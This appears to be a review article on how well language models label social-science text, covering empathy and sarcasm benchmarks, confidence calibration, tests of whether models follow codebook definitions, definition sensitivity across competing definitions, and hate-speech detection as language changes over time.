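The semantic change task is a clear test of reading in context. The model sees two social media posts containing the same word and decides whether the word means the same thing in both. In one pair, an academic asks how to fight "impostor syndrome", and someone else describes running around a table from an "impostor friend". Only the surrounding words distinguish the two senses. The 2026 models scored from 59.8 (Haiku 4.5) to 84.9 (Gemini 3.8 Flash), and four scored above 80.

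Classifying figurative language also mostly tests reading. The model is given a literal sentence and a figurative one, such as "put your heads together", and decides whether the second contains sarcasm, a simile, a metaphor or an idiom. These categories overlap, since a simile can be sarcastic and many idioms are metaphors. In 2023, Ziems and colleagues examined 29 sentences that every model got wrong. In several, the gold label was wrong or the models' label also fit. The fine-tuned classifier's score of 99.2 therefore partly reflects training on which label this dataset uses when more than one fits. The classifier could also learn to use words such as "like" and "as", which often signal a simile.

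Other tasks depend on facts that may not be in the text. For toxicity, the model reads the first two messages of a conversation between Wikipedia editors and predicts whether it will turn nasty later. For power, it predicts from an editor's comments whether that person is an administrator. For persuasion, it predicts whether a Reddit user later credited an argument with changing their mind. For misinformation, it is given only a headline, and one headline marked as likely misinformation is "White House Ousts Top Climate Change Official". Even a perfectly attentive reader would get many of these wrong. The fine-tuned classifier scored only 64.6 on toxicity, so the best 2026 model's score of 63.0 is not a sign of poor reading.

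The emotion task has a different weakness. Its tweets are "weakly labelled", meaning the labels come from an indirect signal rather than from annotators who read each tweet. Ziems and colleagues examined 50 tweets on which all the models had disagreed with the gold label, and judged at least 18 of the labels to be wrong. In other cases two labels were defensible. For example, a tweet praising a "sweet team" for an accomplishment had the gold label love, and a model had answered joy.

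Small models can do very well on emotion recognition. Ibrahim and Zaki also tested open models with at most 9 billion parameters. One with 2 billion scored 81.0 and one with 0.4 billion scored 76.6, far above Opus 5's 61.9. Neither came close to the leading language models on semantic change or figurative language. The two small models had probably learned the labelling habits of this emotion dataset or a similar one. The best 2023 score on emotion, 70.8, may have the same explanation, so it is doubtful that models have become worse at recognising emotions since then.

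On the tasks that depend most on the text itself, the best models of 2026 are good but not perfect, and much better than those of 2023. Implicit hate is the hardest of these to judge, and its categories are also partly technical. For example, the dataset's label for a post claiming that a Jewish professor wants to abolish the white race is "white grievance", but one could easily file it under "stereotypes and misinformation". In 2023, GPT-3.5 overused the stereotype category, mostly for posts that named a social group. Being able to follow such definitions when given them is separate from understanding the post.

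### The empathy result

Empathy is the only task on which all 19 language models of 2026 fail and the fine-tuned classifier does well. The best language model scored 31.4, slightly below random guessing, while the classifier scored 71.6. Taken at face value, these scores show that models that solve hard mathematical problems cannot recognise human sympathy, which is the kind of weakness a stress test should find.

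The empathy task measures whether people ask about someone's problem, not whether they express sympathy. Its texts come from TalkLife, an online peer-support platform where one user describes a problem and another replies. The dataset divides empathy into expressing an emotional reaction, interpreting what the other person is feeling, and exploring the situation to find out more. Clinical psychologists labelled each part separately, and Ziems and colleagues used only exploration. A reply with specific questions about the person's situation counts as "strong exploration", one with general questions as "weak exploration", and one without any questions as "no exploration".

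In one example, someone has spent the day staring at a screen, too hurt to do anything. Another person replies, "I wish I even had the will to play games", and then mentions daydreaming. Many people would see some empathy in this because the second person shares a similar experience, but the correct label is "no exploration" because the reply contains no questions.

If models have learned this rule, the task should be easy. A model that can distinguish two senses of "impostor" can surely detect whether a reply contains a question. Judging whether the question is specific or general is harder, but a model that could only detect questions would still score well above chance.

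The pattern of scores also suggests that poor reading is not the main problem. Each category makes up a third of the 498 dialogues, so guessing gives an accuracy of 33.3%. The 19 language models all score between 33.7% and 39.2%, with hardly any difference between the strongest and the weakest. One of the small open systems, with 0.8 billion parameters, scored higher than all of them, at 39.6%. On semantic change, where reading matters, the stronger models score clearly higher than the weaker ones. Since ability makes so little difference on the dialogues, the models are probably missing information that none of them can work out from the text.

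Ibrahim and Zaki break down the errors of Jev, a new type of model built only for choosing between options. Jev answered "no exploration" to almost everything, so it recognised 92% of the replies without exploration but only 2% of those with strong exploration. A reader with a demanding idea of what it means to explore someone's feelings might make this mistake, but it would be unlikely if they knew that a specific question was enough for the top category.

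Ziems and colleagues had offered a similar explanation in 2023. They thought empathy and character tropes were difficult because experts use these terms differently from the way models learn them in training. The fine-tuned classifier did not have this problem, because it learned the psychologists' distinctions from labelled examples. For the older models, however, a few examples in the prompt were not enough. The largest FLAN model's score rose from 34.7 to 41.5 with three examples, but the score of the second largest fell from 35.9 to 28.2 with five.

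The models therefore probably understood the dialogues but did not know the labelling convention or did not apply it. Ibrahim and Zaki kept the 2023 prompts to make their results comparable, so their study cannot distinguish this explanation from a failure to understand the dialogues. A simple test would be to give current models the psychologists' full definitions, then a few dozen labelled dialogues, and see at which step the score rises. If it stayed near 31 even then, the case for a real weakness in understanding would be much stronger.

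### Do models know when they are likely to be wrong?

A researcher can tolerate errors if the model indicates which labels are doubtful, because people can then check them. This requires good calibration, a match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Ibrahim and Zaki asked each language model to add a confidence rating from 0 to 100 to its answer. Jev, which the company TypeSafe released in September 2026, is a "decision model" that returns a probability for every option and a confidence score instead of producing text.

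The standard measure is expected calibration error. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence on 100 texts and gets 60 of them right. The gap is 30 points, or 0.30. To calculate the error over a whole task, researchers sort the texts into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin and take an average in which larger bins count for more:

calibration error = sum over bins of (texts in bin ÷ all texts) × |accuracy − average confidence|

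The table shows the median over 15 tasks, since Ibrahim and Zaki set aside three others as a pilot. A score of zero is perfect. The middle columns show how often a model was at least 90% confident on a typical task and how often those answers were right.

| Model | Median calibration error | Texts with at least 90% confidence | Accuracy on those texts | Calibration error on empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
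| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 25.9% | 86.2% | 0.514 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.073 | 19.2% | 95.3% | 0.518 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.075 | 9.5% | 94.2% | 0.532 |
| Jev | 0.157 | 37.6% | 81.5% | 0.538 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.189 | 74.2% | 79.7% | 0.618 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.233 | 76.3% | 73.8% | 0.618 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.333 | 86.2% | 63.7% | 0.615 |

Earlier research found that language models are systematically overconfident when they state their confidence in words. That still holds for most of the 19 models, but much less for the three larger Claude models. Part of their lead comes from how the error was measured. They tend to report their confidence in a few round numbers, and when Ibrahim and Zaki used bins with equal numbers of texts, Sonnet 5's error doubled to 0.156, about the same as Jev's. Opus 5's error was still lower, at 0.089. DeepSeek V3.2 often gave no estimate, returning a negative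 number for 55% of the texts.

Some of the overconfidence is easy to correct. Ibrahim and Zaki used the three pilot tasks to find one adjustment for each model, then applied that adjustment to the other 15 tasks. The error of Llama 4 Scout, an open model, fell from 0.312 to 0.060, and that of Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.233 to 0.076. These models overstate their confidence by a fairly constant amount, so a researcher with a small set of gold labels can largely correct it.

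A low calibration error does not make a model useful. A model that guesses among three options and always reports 33% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no help in deciding which labels to check. One tiny decision model in the study had a lower median calibration error than Jev, yet its confidence barely separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

Jev's confidence was informative on most tasks. Ibrahim and Zaki kept its label when it was at least 80% confident and passed the remaining texts to Gemini 3.8 Flash. On the median task, this combination was right 67.4% of the time, compared with 67.8% for Gemini alone, and cost 56% as much as Gemini. Jev alone trailed the best language model on 14 of the 15 tasks, by a median of 11.6 points of macro-F1.

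The method fails on empathy. Jev was at least 90% confident about 78% of the dialogues but right about only 38% of those, hardly better than guessing. Ibrahim and Zaki present this as the decision model's clearest failure, but their own results show that the problem was not unique to Jev. All 19 language models had a calibration error between 0.48 and 0.64 on this task, and 13 did worse than Jev. Opus 5, the best calibrated model overall, did almost as badly.

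The models' overconfidence is stronger evidence of a weakness than their low accuracy. A model can't be expected to guess a convention it never learned, but a careful research assistant who was unsure what the psychologists meant by "exploration" would say so. The models instead gave their own interpretation with great confidence. Researchers can't detect the error from confidence alone, because it is high both on figurative language, where the models are usually right, and on empathy, where they are usually wrong. Ibrahim and Zaki therefore advise researchers to check a model's confidence against a small set of gold labels for every new construct, since good calibration on one is weak evidence of good calibration on the next.

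### Sarcasm in invented posts

The best low-cost models get near-perfect scores on ContentBench, much higher than those above, even for sarcasm. Much of the difference comes from how Haman made the invented posts.

Haman had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each write half of the posts, with instructions to make them easy for a person to understand but misleading to a model that relies on keywords. The sarcastic posts usually combine lavish praise with feeble evidence. In one, the writer is "deeply impressed" by a study in which mindfulness before exams raised scores by 0.8 points out of 100. In another, the writer admires a result that holds in every analysis "provided participant 12 remains in the sample". To recognize the sarcasm in the second post, the reader has to know that a finding that depends on one person is worthless. Only 11 of the 59 models classified the first post correctly, and 12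 the second. Nearly all the others took the posts for genuine praise.

The benchmark also has a separate set of 500 sarcastic posts, all of which GPT-3.5 Turbo had misread. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified all of them, and the other models in the top ten identified at least 96%. Llama 3.2 3B, small enough to run on an ordinary computer, identified only 4%. These runs date from September 2025, and the models were cheap even then. Studies from 2023 that found language models unable to recognise this sort of irony are out of date.

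The result is less certain to hold for real posts. Requiring three strong models to agree on each label removed just 18 of the 518 candidates for the main set. The posts were clear from the start because a model had written each one to fit a given category and make a single point. Real sarcasm often depends on who is speaking, what they said earlier and whom they are answering, and an invented post of about 80 words contains none of this context.

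Two of the three models that decided the labels also wrote the posts. A high score therefore shows that cheap models interpret these posts as more expensive models from the same families do, and people might not always agree with that interpretation. Haman's own check of the labels should have caught obvious mistakes, but one reader who already knows the intended answer cannot show how many others would have taken the praise literally.

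## Do models apply the researcher's definition or their own?

The low empathy scores may be due to missing definitions. Halterman and Keith point out in *What is a protest anyway?* that the prompts Ziems and colleagues wrote mostly left out the definitions of the categories. Putting the codebook in the prompt would help only if the model follows the written definition rather than the everyday meaning of the category's name.

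The category "protest" shows what can go wrong, because datasets define it differently. The Crowd Counting Consortium (CCC) uses it for a crowd that gathers in public to object to a person or organisation at or near the spot, or to a recent event. The protest category of the CAMEO event scheme also includes hunger strikes, boycotts and blocked roads. A prisoner's hunger strike for better conditions is therefore a protest under CAMEO's rules but not under the CCC's definition. A large gathering in support of a new law belongs in neither protest category.

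Many newspaper readers would call both events protests. A model that relied on the everyday meaning would label both as protests whichever codebook was in its prompt, so its counts would measure neither codebook's concept. A researcher comparing the counts from the two codebooks would find them almost identical and might wrongly conclude that the choice of definition makes no difference.

A model can score well on accuracy without applying the codebook's definition of a category, because that definition and the everyday meaning agree on most texts. To find out which the model is using, researchers have to change the codebook and see whether the model's labels change.

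### Seven tests of rule-following

In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith devised seven behavioural tests of this kind. They ran them on BFRS, the dataset of political violence in Pakistan, using four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, released in 2023 and 2024.

Three of the tests check whether the model can find answers that are already in the prompt, which requires no judgement. In the legal-labels test, it only has to answer with a category that exists in the codebook. In definition recovery, it has to name the category that matches a definition copied word for word from the codebook. The in-context examples test does the same with the codebook's examples. Three of the models did well, but OLMo-7B did so badly that Halterman and Keith dropped it.

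The order test listed the categories in reverse and then in random order. The rules stayed the same, so the labels should have too, but all four models changed some labels. None of these four tests needs gold labels, so a researcher can run them before anyone has labelled any texts.

The other three tests do need gold labels, and Halterman and Keith ran them on Mistral-7B and Llama-8B. For the exclusion test, they added a note to the codebook that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and they added the sentence "And we also support elephants" to the document. They ran each model with the note alone, the sentence alone, both, and neither. The model should drop its original label only when both are present, and it passes only if it is right in all four cases. It fails if it ignores the note or if the sentence alone changes its label. Both models did poorly on this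 test.

In the generic-label test, Halterman and Keith replaced names such as "riot" with "LABEL_1", "LABEL_2" and so on but kept the definitions, so a model that uses the definitions should do just as well. In the swapped-label test, they shuffled the real names among the definitions. If the definition of a riot appeared under the name "assassination", the correct answer for a report of a riot was "assassination". Both models did worse in both tests than with the original names, so they had been relying on what the names mean.

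Halterman and Keith also removed parts of the codebook from Mistral-7B's prompt to see which parts mattered. Its score fell as they took out the clarifications and examples, but rose when they then removed the definitions too, leaving only the category names. In a sample of its answers, they found a news story that Mistral-7B had labelled a rally, apparently because the word "rally" was in the first sentence, although the event clearly met the codebook's definition of a demonstration.

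These results are for small models from two or more years ago, and Halterman and Keith expected newer models to surpass them quickly. The tests have remained more useful, and other researchers have since adapted them.

### When the names and the definitions conflict

*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) used three of the tests on a harder kind of event coding. The model reads a news report in which two actors are marked and chooses which of 15 categories in PLOVER, a scheme based on CAMEO, describes what one is doing to the other. The words "hunger strike", for example, are not enough to determine the label. If an activist announces a hunger strike against the security forces, the label is "threaten", but it is "protest" if he carries it out and "yield" if he ends it after negotiations.

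Four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters did better with a fuller codebook. Their average macro-F1 was 0.457 with category names alone, 0.574 with short definitions, and 0.633 when He and colleagues added examples and rules for difficult cases. But reversing the order of the entries in the fullest codebook changed 21.2% of the labels on a subset of 312 texts. Accuracy hardly moved, from 0.619 to 0.625, because the new errors and the new correct answers roughly cancelled out. Li and Fang found the same pattern in a newer model, GPT-5.4-nano. Reversing the order of the Manifesto Project's codes within each policy domain changed 24.1% of its answers, but its accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points.

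He and colleagues then changed the names. With meaningless placeholders and short definitions, the models scored a weighted F1 of 0.566. With the real names shuffled among the same definitions, they scored 0.105. Across all five prompting methods, the score with shuffled names ranged from 0.064 to 0.191. The models could evidently match a text to the right definition when the name was meaningless, but not when it suggested something else.

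He and colleagues warn that the low scores do not isolate the effect of familiar names. The old names remained in the instructions and some of the definitions, and the prompts with shuffled names also kept the original examples of how to answer. The models therefore received contradictory instructions. The study also did not test people on the same prompts, and a research assistant who found the definition of a riot under the heading "assassination" might well assume a misprint.

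A low score also does not show what the model did instead. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave each definition the name of another category too, but recorded whether each answer followed the new pairing, kept the original label or did neither. They used three of the datasets that Halterman and Keith had prepared. The results cover 1,000 texts per dataset and ten sets of pairings for Mistral-7B, and 200 texts and one set for the larger Llama-3.3-70B.

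| Texts | Model | Followed the new arrangement | Kept the original label | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests (CCC) | Mistral-7B | 10.8% | 55.8% | 33.5% |
| US protests (CCC) | Llama-3.3-70B | 24.5% | 57.0% | 18.5% |
| Violence in Pakistan (BFRS) | Mistral-7B | 12.9% | 20.9% | 66.2% |
| Violence in Pakistan (BFRS) | Llama-3.3-70B | 24.5% | 45.0% | 30.5% |
| Party manifestos | Mistral-7B | 3.2% | 30.3% | 66.5% |
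| Party manifestos | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 49.5% | 50.5% |

On the US protests, Mistral-7B followed the new arrangement slightly less often than the 12.5% expected from picking at random among the eight names in the codebook. Llama-3.3-70B followed it more often than Mistral-7B on both sets of events, but it also kept the original label more often on all three datasets. In many cases, the contradiction seems to have disrupted the models' classifications more than it shifted them to the new labels, since Mistral-7B gave neither the original label nor the new one for about two thirds of the reports from Pakistan.

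Mishra and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the original human labels and repeated the test. Fine-tuning made both models keep the original label more often on all three datasets, by between 4.6 and 29.4 percentage points. It had little effect on how often they followed the definitions, with changes ranging from a drop of about 4 points to a rise of 2. The large gain that Halterman and Keith got from fine-tuning on BFRS therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to apply the codebook's definitions. It may have learned only which texts go with which label names, and if the researchers revised the codebook, it might keep applying the old rules.

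Examples had far more influence than definitions. For each text to be labelled, Mishra and colleagues added similar texts that people had labelled to the prompt. When the definitions had new names but the examples kept their old labels, Mistral-7B scored at most 0.025 against the new labels. When the examples also had the new labels, it scored between 0.485 and 0.704. Even a small, old model can use familiar words in an unfamiliar way, given enough examples.

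Neither team tested a leading model of 2026. Both teams also tested an extreme conflict between a word's given definition and its everyday meaning, since no researcher defines "assassination" as a riot. Researchers usually start from the everyday meaning and narrow or widen it, for example by requiring at least 50 participants.

### Swapping one real definition for another

Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues tested this more ordinary situation in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (November 2026). They collected 25 definitions of protest, assassination, terrorism, hate speech, climate contrarianism and fake news from well-known datasets and studies. Three models, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5, labelled the same texts once with each definition of a concept, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. The possible labels were "include", "exclude"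 and "indeterminate". "Indeterminate" was meant for texts that lacked a fact the definition required, such as the size of a crowd.

There were 3,249 texts about possible protests. The assassination texts were news articles, and the team used them again for terrorism. Each of the other three concepts had 600 texts. For any two definitions, the disagreement is the share of texts that get different labels:

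disagreement = texts with different labels under the two definitions ÷ texts labelled under both

Definition sensitivity is the average of this figure over all pairs of competing definitions of a concept. Protest has five definitions, which make ten pairs, and each of the other concepts has four, which make six.

Labels might change just because the prompt is worded differently. As a control, the team wrote two paraphrases of some definitions, keeping the rules the same. The paraphrase floor is the average disagreement between labels produced with different wordings of the same definition. If a model uses the rules, its definition sensitivity should be well above this floor. Each cell in the table gives definition sensitivity followed by the paraphrase floor.

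| Concept | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.6 27B | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | 39.5% / 5.6% | 44.1% / 8.7% | 47.1% / 12.0% |
| Assassination | 53.7% / 11.7% | 40.3% / 15.2% | 48.6% / 12.1% |
| Terrorism | 41.1% / 13.8% | 22.1% / 10.9% | 38.8% / 13.9% |
| Hate speech | 3.4% / 1.6% | 5.0% / 2.2% | 2.9% / 1.4% |
| Climate contrarianism | 19.9% / 7.6% | 30.4% / 11.8% | 21.0% / 11.8% |
| Fake news | 17.2% / 9.7% | 14.3% / 4.9% | 61.0% / 22.2% |

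Swapping definitions changed 2.9% to 61.0% of the labels, while paraphrasing them changed 1.4% to 22.2%. For every concept and model, swapping changed 1.8 to 7.0 times as many labels as paraphrasing. A model that ignored definitions would not have shown this gap, so these models do respond to what a definition requires.

In some cases it is easy to see why the models' answers changed with the definition. One text describes about a dozen people outside a high school who wanted a school board member to resign. All three models counted this as a protest under the definition from ACLED, a conflict dataset, which requires at least three participants. They excluded it under the definition from the Mass Mobilization Protest Data, which requires at least 50, and gave that minimum as the reason. In another text, militants stabbed a government minister, who survived. The models included the stabbing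 under a definition of assassination that covers failed attempts and excluded it under one that requires the target to die.

The size of the effect depends on the texts as well as the models. The team deliberately chose many borderline cases for protest and assassination, which raises those figures. The hate speech texts were a random sample of online comments, and no model labelled more than 3.3% of them as hateful under any definition. With so few hateful comments, most texts get the same label whichever definition is in the prompt, so the low sensitivity there does not mean that scholars agree about hate speech or that the models ignored the definitions.

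When the team gave Claude Sonnet 5 the same assassination prompts and texts again, 12.2% of its labels still changed, about as many as after a paraphrase.

### Why the fake news figure misleads

Claude Sonnet 5 hardly distinguished between the texts on fake news. Its 61.0% on that task is the highest figure in the table, but it isn't good evidence that this model is the most responsive to definitions.

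Each text is a one-sentence claim, so it lacks the facts about the publishing outlet that some definitions of fake news depend on. In these cases, an annotator can reasonably answer either "exclude" or "indeterminate". Claude Sonnet 5 received the claims in 12 batches of 50 and tended to give a whole batch the same answer. It excluded nearly every claim under a definition by the economists Allcott and Gentzkow, and called nearly every claim indeterminate under the definitions by Gelfert and by Zhou and Zafarani. Under a definition by Lazer and colleagues, it called four batches indeterminate and excluded the other eight.

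These answers are enough to reproduce the figure. Allcott and Gentzkow's definition disagrees with each of the two "indeterminate" definitions on about 100% of the claims, and with Lazer and colleagues' on four batches out of 12, or 33%. Lazer and colleagues' definition disagrees with each of the two "indeterminate" definitions on the other eight batches, or 67%. The two "indeterminate" definitions agree with each other. The average is:

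(100 + 100 + 33 + 67 + 67 + 0) ÷ 6 ≈ 61%

The high paraphrase floor has the same cause. The model excluded every claim under both paraphrases of Lazer and colleagues' definition, so its labels were identical for the two paraphrases but differed from those for the original wording on 33% of the claims. The average difference across the three pairs of wordings is 22.2%. When Mamaev and colleagues reran one of the four odd batches with the same prompt, all 50 labels switched from "indeterminate" to "exclude".

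The 61.0% therefore rests on a dozen all-or-nothing choices rather than 600 separate judgements. It would also make almost no difference to a researcher counting fake news, because Claude Sonnet 5 put no more than 0.8% of the claims in that category under any definition.

### Responding to a definition is not applying it correctly

The fake news case shows that a model can be highly sensitive to definitions without applying any of them to the text. Mamaev and colleagues had no gold labels and say they cannot vouch for the accuracy of any label, but their results allow some indirect checks. This table shows the share of the same 3,249 texts that each model counted as protests.

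| Definition | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.6 27B | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-National Time-Series Data Archive | 9.1% | 5.5% | 8.8% |
| Mass Mobilization Protest Data | 11.4% | 9.0% | 12.3% |
| ACLED | 29.7% | 22.4% | 54.4% |
| CCC, 2024 edition | 61.3% | 57.6% | 70.3% |
| CCC, 2021 edition | 68.6% | 66.1% | 72.0% |

All three models put the definitions in the same order from strictest to loosest, which would be unlikely if they were ignoring the rules. But under ACLED's definition, Claude Sonnet 5 found more than twice as many protests as Qwen 3.6, a gap large enough that their labels must differ on at least 32% of the texts. If each text has one correct label under ACLED's rules, the two models' error rates add up to at least 32%. The models could restate the rules, so an inability to do so doesn't explain the errors. When the team quizzed them on the protest and assassination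 definitions before the experiment, each got at least 48 of 50 questions right.

Another check uses the two definitions of assassination that differ only in whether the target has to die. Every text that meets the stricter definition must also meet the looser one. Models included 90.4% to 95.5% of the texts under both definitions when they included them under the stricter one. For the other 4.5% to 9.6%, the model's labels were inconsistent.

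The two editions of the CCC's codebook offer a similar test. The 2024 edition no longer covers labour strikes or the pickets of striking workers, so the models should find fewer protests with it. All three did, and nearly all the switches between "include" and "exclude" went in the right direction. Claude Sonnet 5 switched 309 texts from "include" to "exclude" and only 14 the other way. Yet the share it labelled "include" fell by just 1.7 percentage points, or about 55 texts, so about 240 more texts must have moved from "indeterminate" to "include" than moved back. A stricter definition doesn't obviously explain that shift. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 hardly show it.

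### Right domain, wrong code

ManifestoBench, Li and Fang's benchmark of party manifestos, has official labels to compare the models' answers with. The models identified the right policy domain much more often than the right code. The gap is largest in economic policy, where they often identified the subject but picked the wrong code.

To test how much of the problem would remain if the model didn't have to find the domain, Li and Fang gave four cheaper models the correct domain and only the codes within it. Accuracy against the official codes rose by 21 to 29 percentage points, but only to between 50.2% and 55.4%. Always choosing the most common code in the domain would have scored 22.7%.

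In another version, the prompt named the correct domain but still listed all 56 codes. GPT-5.4-nano scored 41.7% with this prompt and 55.4% with the shorter list. An annotator who accepted that a passage was about the economy could ignore the codes for education and foreign policy without having them removed. The shorter list may have helped in other ways too, but the difference suggests that the model did not fully use the domain given in the prompt.

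The most frequent mistake for all eight models in the study was to label passages coded "Anti-Growth Economy: Positive" as "Environmental Protection". The stronger GPT, Gemini and Qwen models were more accurate overall than the cheaper ones, but they made this mistake on 60 to 64% of these passages, compared with 38 to 51% for the cheaper models. A passage against economic growth often sounds like a passage about the environment, and a reader can't tell from the codes' titles which one to prefer.

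The prompt may have caused this. It contained the titles of the codes, some decision rules and eight short examples, but not the full handbook that the project's annotators use. Li and Fang attached the handbook in pilot runs and saw no improvement, though they did not report those runs as formal results. The models also confused "Equality: Positive" with "Welfare State Expansion", even though the prompt explained the difference.

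People also find these codes difficult. In a 2012 experiment by Mikhaylov and colleagues, people coded extracts from British and New Zealand manifestos. Li and Fang recalculated the results and found that, on average, people matched the official codes 47% of the time on the British text and 60% on the New Zealand text. ManifestoBERTa, a small model that the Manifesto Project fine-tuned on its own labelled data, matched 51.9% on a subset of ManifestoBench, compared with 33.7% for GPT-5.4-nano. The people and the models coded different passages, so their scores are not directly comparable, but the results suggest that a perfect score is unrealistic.

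### Stubborn associations or missing rules?

Models may make these errors because they rely on associations from their training. The training data uses the word "riot" in its ordinary sense many times, and one paragraph of a codebook may not be enough to override that sense. The experiments with shuffled names support this explanation, at least for models released before 2025.

The other explanation is that codebooks leave out rules that the original annotators knew. Annotators usually train together, discuss hard cases and settle on conventions that nobody writes down. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) gives the example of Tom Hunter's codebook for political credit-claiming, which sorts statements about European summits by whether the speaker claims credit, shares it, shifts blame or merely describes. After several rounds of training, Hunter's annotators reached a Krippendorff's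 alpha of 0.78. Other people who worked only from the published codebook reached about 0.43. A model given the same codebook has no more guidance than these people had, but researchers score it against the trained annotators' labels.

Tai and Li propose a codebook audit to tell the two explanations apart. The researcher finds the categories the model handles worst, identifies what it confuses them with, and compares five to ten of the affected texts with the codebook's rules. If the rules clearly support the gold label, the model made a mistake. If they support the model's answer, or if similar texts have different gold labels, the problem is in the gold labels. If the rules are vague or contradict each other, the codebook needs rewording. Sometimes rewording can't fix the problem because the researcher has never decided where the boundary between the categories should be.

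On the BFRS dataset, Llama-3.3-70B did worst on the category "other", labelling 30% of those reports as assassinations. The codebook defines an assassination as a deliberate killing of a particular target, but a clarification adds that the category applies when "a body is found with bullet wounds or other marks of violence". A model that takes the clarification literally will label an unexplained killing an assassination and be marked wrong, even though it followed the codebook.

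Tai and Li reworded both entries, so that a body with bullet wounds counts as an assassination only if the report indicates that someone singled out the victim. On new texts, the F1 for "other" rose from 0.429 to 0.535, and the F1 for "riot" rose from 0.725 to 0.771 although its definition had not changed. They did not reword another weak category, government attacks on civilians. Its gold labels were inconsistent, with different labels on near-identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses.

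In the credit-claiming codebook, one rule treated statements that Europe "must" or "should" do something as descriptive, while another allowed speakers to claim credit for future actions. Resolving the conflict raised macro-F1 from 0.651 to 0.679. The gain is modest, and an F1 of 0.535 for "other" is still poor, so vague wording explains only part of the errors. The gain shows only that the model reproduces the existing labels better. Testing whether the new rules are clearer in general would require giving both versions to people.

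Different models also do better with different wording. When Tai and Li repeated the work with Gemma 4 31B, the new BFRS rules helped it too, but the new credit-claiming rule did not bring the same gains. A further revision based on Gemma's errors raised its score for shared credit by 0.044 but lowered Llama's by 0.029. This suggests that missing rules are not the whole problem, since a clearer rule would then be expected to help every model.

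Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) report a more favourable result in *Much Ado about Prompting*, which used codebooks from experimental economics almost unchanged as prompts. Agreement with human annotators reached between 82% and 88% on three tasks. One task was to decide whether a message in an economic game contains a promise, and the other two were to work out how many steps ahead a player is reasoning. A level 1 player, for instance, responds to opponents who do not think strategically, and a level 2 player responds to level 1 opponents. Detailed instructions helped more with these levels of reasoning, a technical idea that is probably uncommon in training data, than with promises, which models already recognise. The extra detail helped the larger models, GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.5 397B, but it did not reliably help the smaller ones and sometimes made their results worse.

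These scores probably overstate the models' performance, because Çelebi and Penczynski kept only the messages on which two people had agreed. Still, they fit the other evidence. "Level 2", like "LABEL_2", has no everyday meaning that could compete with the definition. Models seem to learn an unfamiliar category from a codebook fairly well, but they have more trouble when the codebook gives a familiar name an unusual meaning.

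Both explanations are probably partly right for the models of 2026, but missing rules deserve more weight than they did when Halterman and Keith ran their tests. Current models change their labels when a definition states a clear requirement, such as a minimum of 50 participants. When the rule is vague, contradictory or absent, their errors are harder to attribute to persistent associations. Repeating the tests with shuffled names on the leading models, using prompts that contain no trace of the old names, would strengthen the evidence.

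### A better model cannot supply a missing definition

In *What is a protest anyway?*, Halterman and Keith separate two kinds of error. A scoring error, the only kind that more accurate models reduce, occurs when the annotator misapplies a clear codebook. A conceptualisation error occurs when the codebook leaves out part of what the researcher means, so that even an annotator who follows it perfectly mislabels some texts.

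Halterman and Keith worry that language models tempt researchers to skip defining a concept. Research assistants given a vague instruction ask questions, such as whether labour strikes count or how many people have to be present, and these questions force the researcher to decide. A model given the instruction "Classify as protest: yes/no" returns a plausible label for every text, which Halterman and Keith call silent failure.

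Halterman and Keith illustrate the damage with a simulation in which their political scientist wants to know how peaceful protests affect votes. In the simulation, peaceful protests have a positive effect and violent events have a strong negative one. The complete codebook excludes violence, but the incomplete one does not mention it, so annotators using the latter count violent events as protests. These make up about a quarter of the events they label as protests. Halterman and Keith then applied a statistical correction that uses 1,000 expert labels to adjust for mistakes in 10,000 model labels. With the complete codebook, the corrected estimates centred on the true effect, and a more accurate model made them more precise. With the incomplete codebook, the estimates were too low even when the model made no mistakes, because the experts had used the same faulty definition.

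No codebook can cover every case, so Halterman and Keith suggest two standards for judging whether one is complete enough. First, it should settle every question that specialists consider relevant to the concept, which for protest includes questions about violence, numbers and location. Second, two experts working separately from the codebook alone should agree almost perfectly. The published credit-claiming codebook falls far short of the second standard, with an alpha of about 0.43, and a benchmark that used it would penalise models for not following rules that it doesn't contain.

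## What happens when meanings change over time or between languages?

A researcher writes a codebook at one time and in one language, but may apply it to decades of newspapers or to posts from several countries. The right label for a text can then change even though the codebook stays the same.

Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025), in *Hatevolution*, give the example of "gammon", a word for a kind of ham that in Britain also became an insult for angry, red-faced, usually older men with right-wing views. An annotator who knows only the food will misread the insult. The words around "gammon" have also changed, because posts containing it used to be about dinner and are now often about politics. Even an annotator who knows what the insult means can choose the wrong label, because many definitions of hate speech cover attacks on people's race or religion but not on their politics.

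What these categories cover also changes over time. Some groups reclaim slurs once used against them, and some terms for Asian communities became more offensive during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Twenty models and six years of posts

Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested how well 20 models detect hate speech as language changes. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, a DeepSeek model, 11 open models from the FLAN and mT0 families, four fine-tuned hate speech classifiers, and two moderation tools, including Perspective API. The prompt told the language models to classify each text as "respectful" or "toxic" without defining either word.

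The first test used 3,000 English-language Reddit posts from a Singaporean dataset, dated 2017 to 2022. So that each year counted equally, the team calculated macro-F1 for every year and took the average:

time-sensitive macro-F1 = (macro-F1 in 2017 + … + macro-F1 in 2022) ÷ 6

GPT-4o scored highest, at 0.71. But for most models, the F1 score for hateful posts fell over the period while the score for other posts rose. GPT-4o's score for hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that models rely too much on older associations, such as gammon with ham, and miss newer ones.

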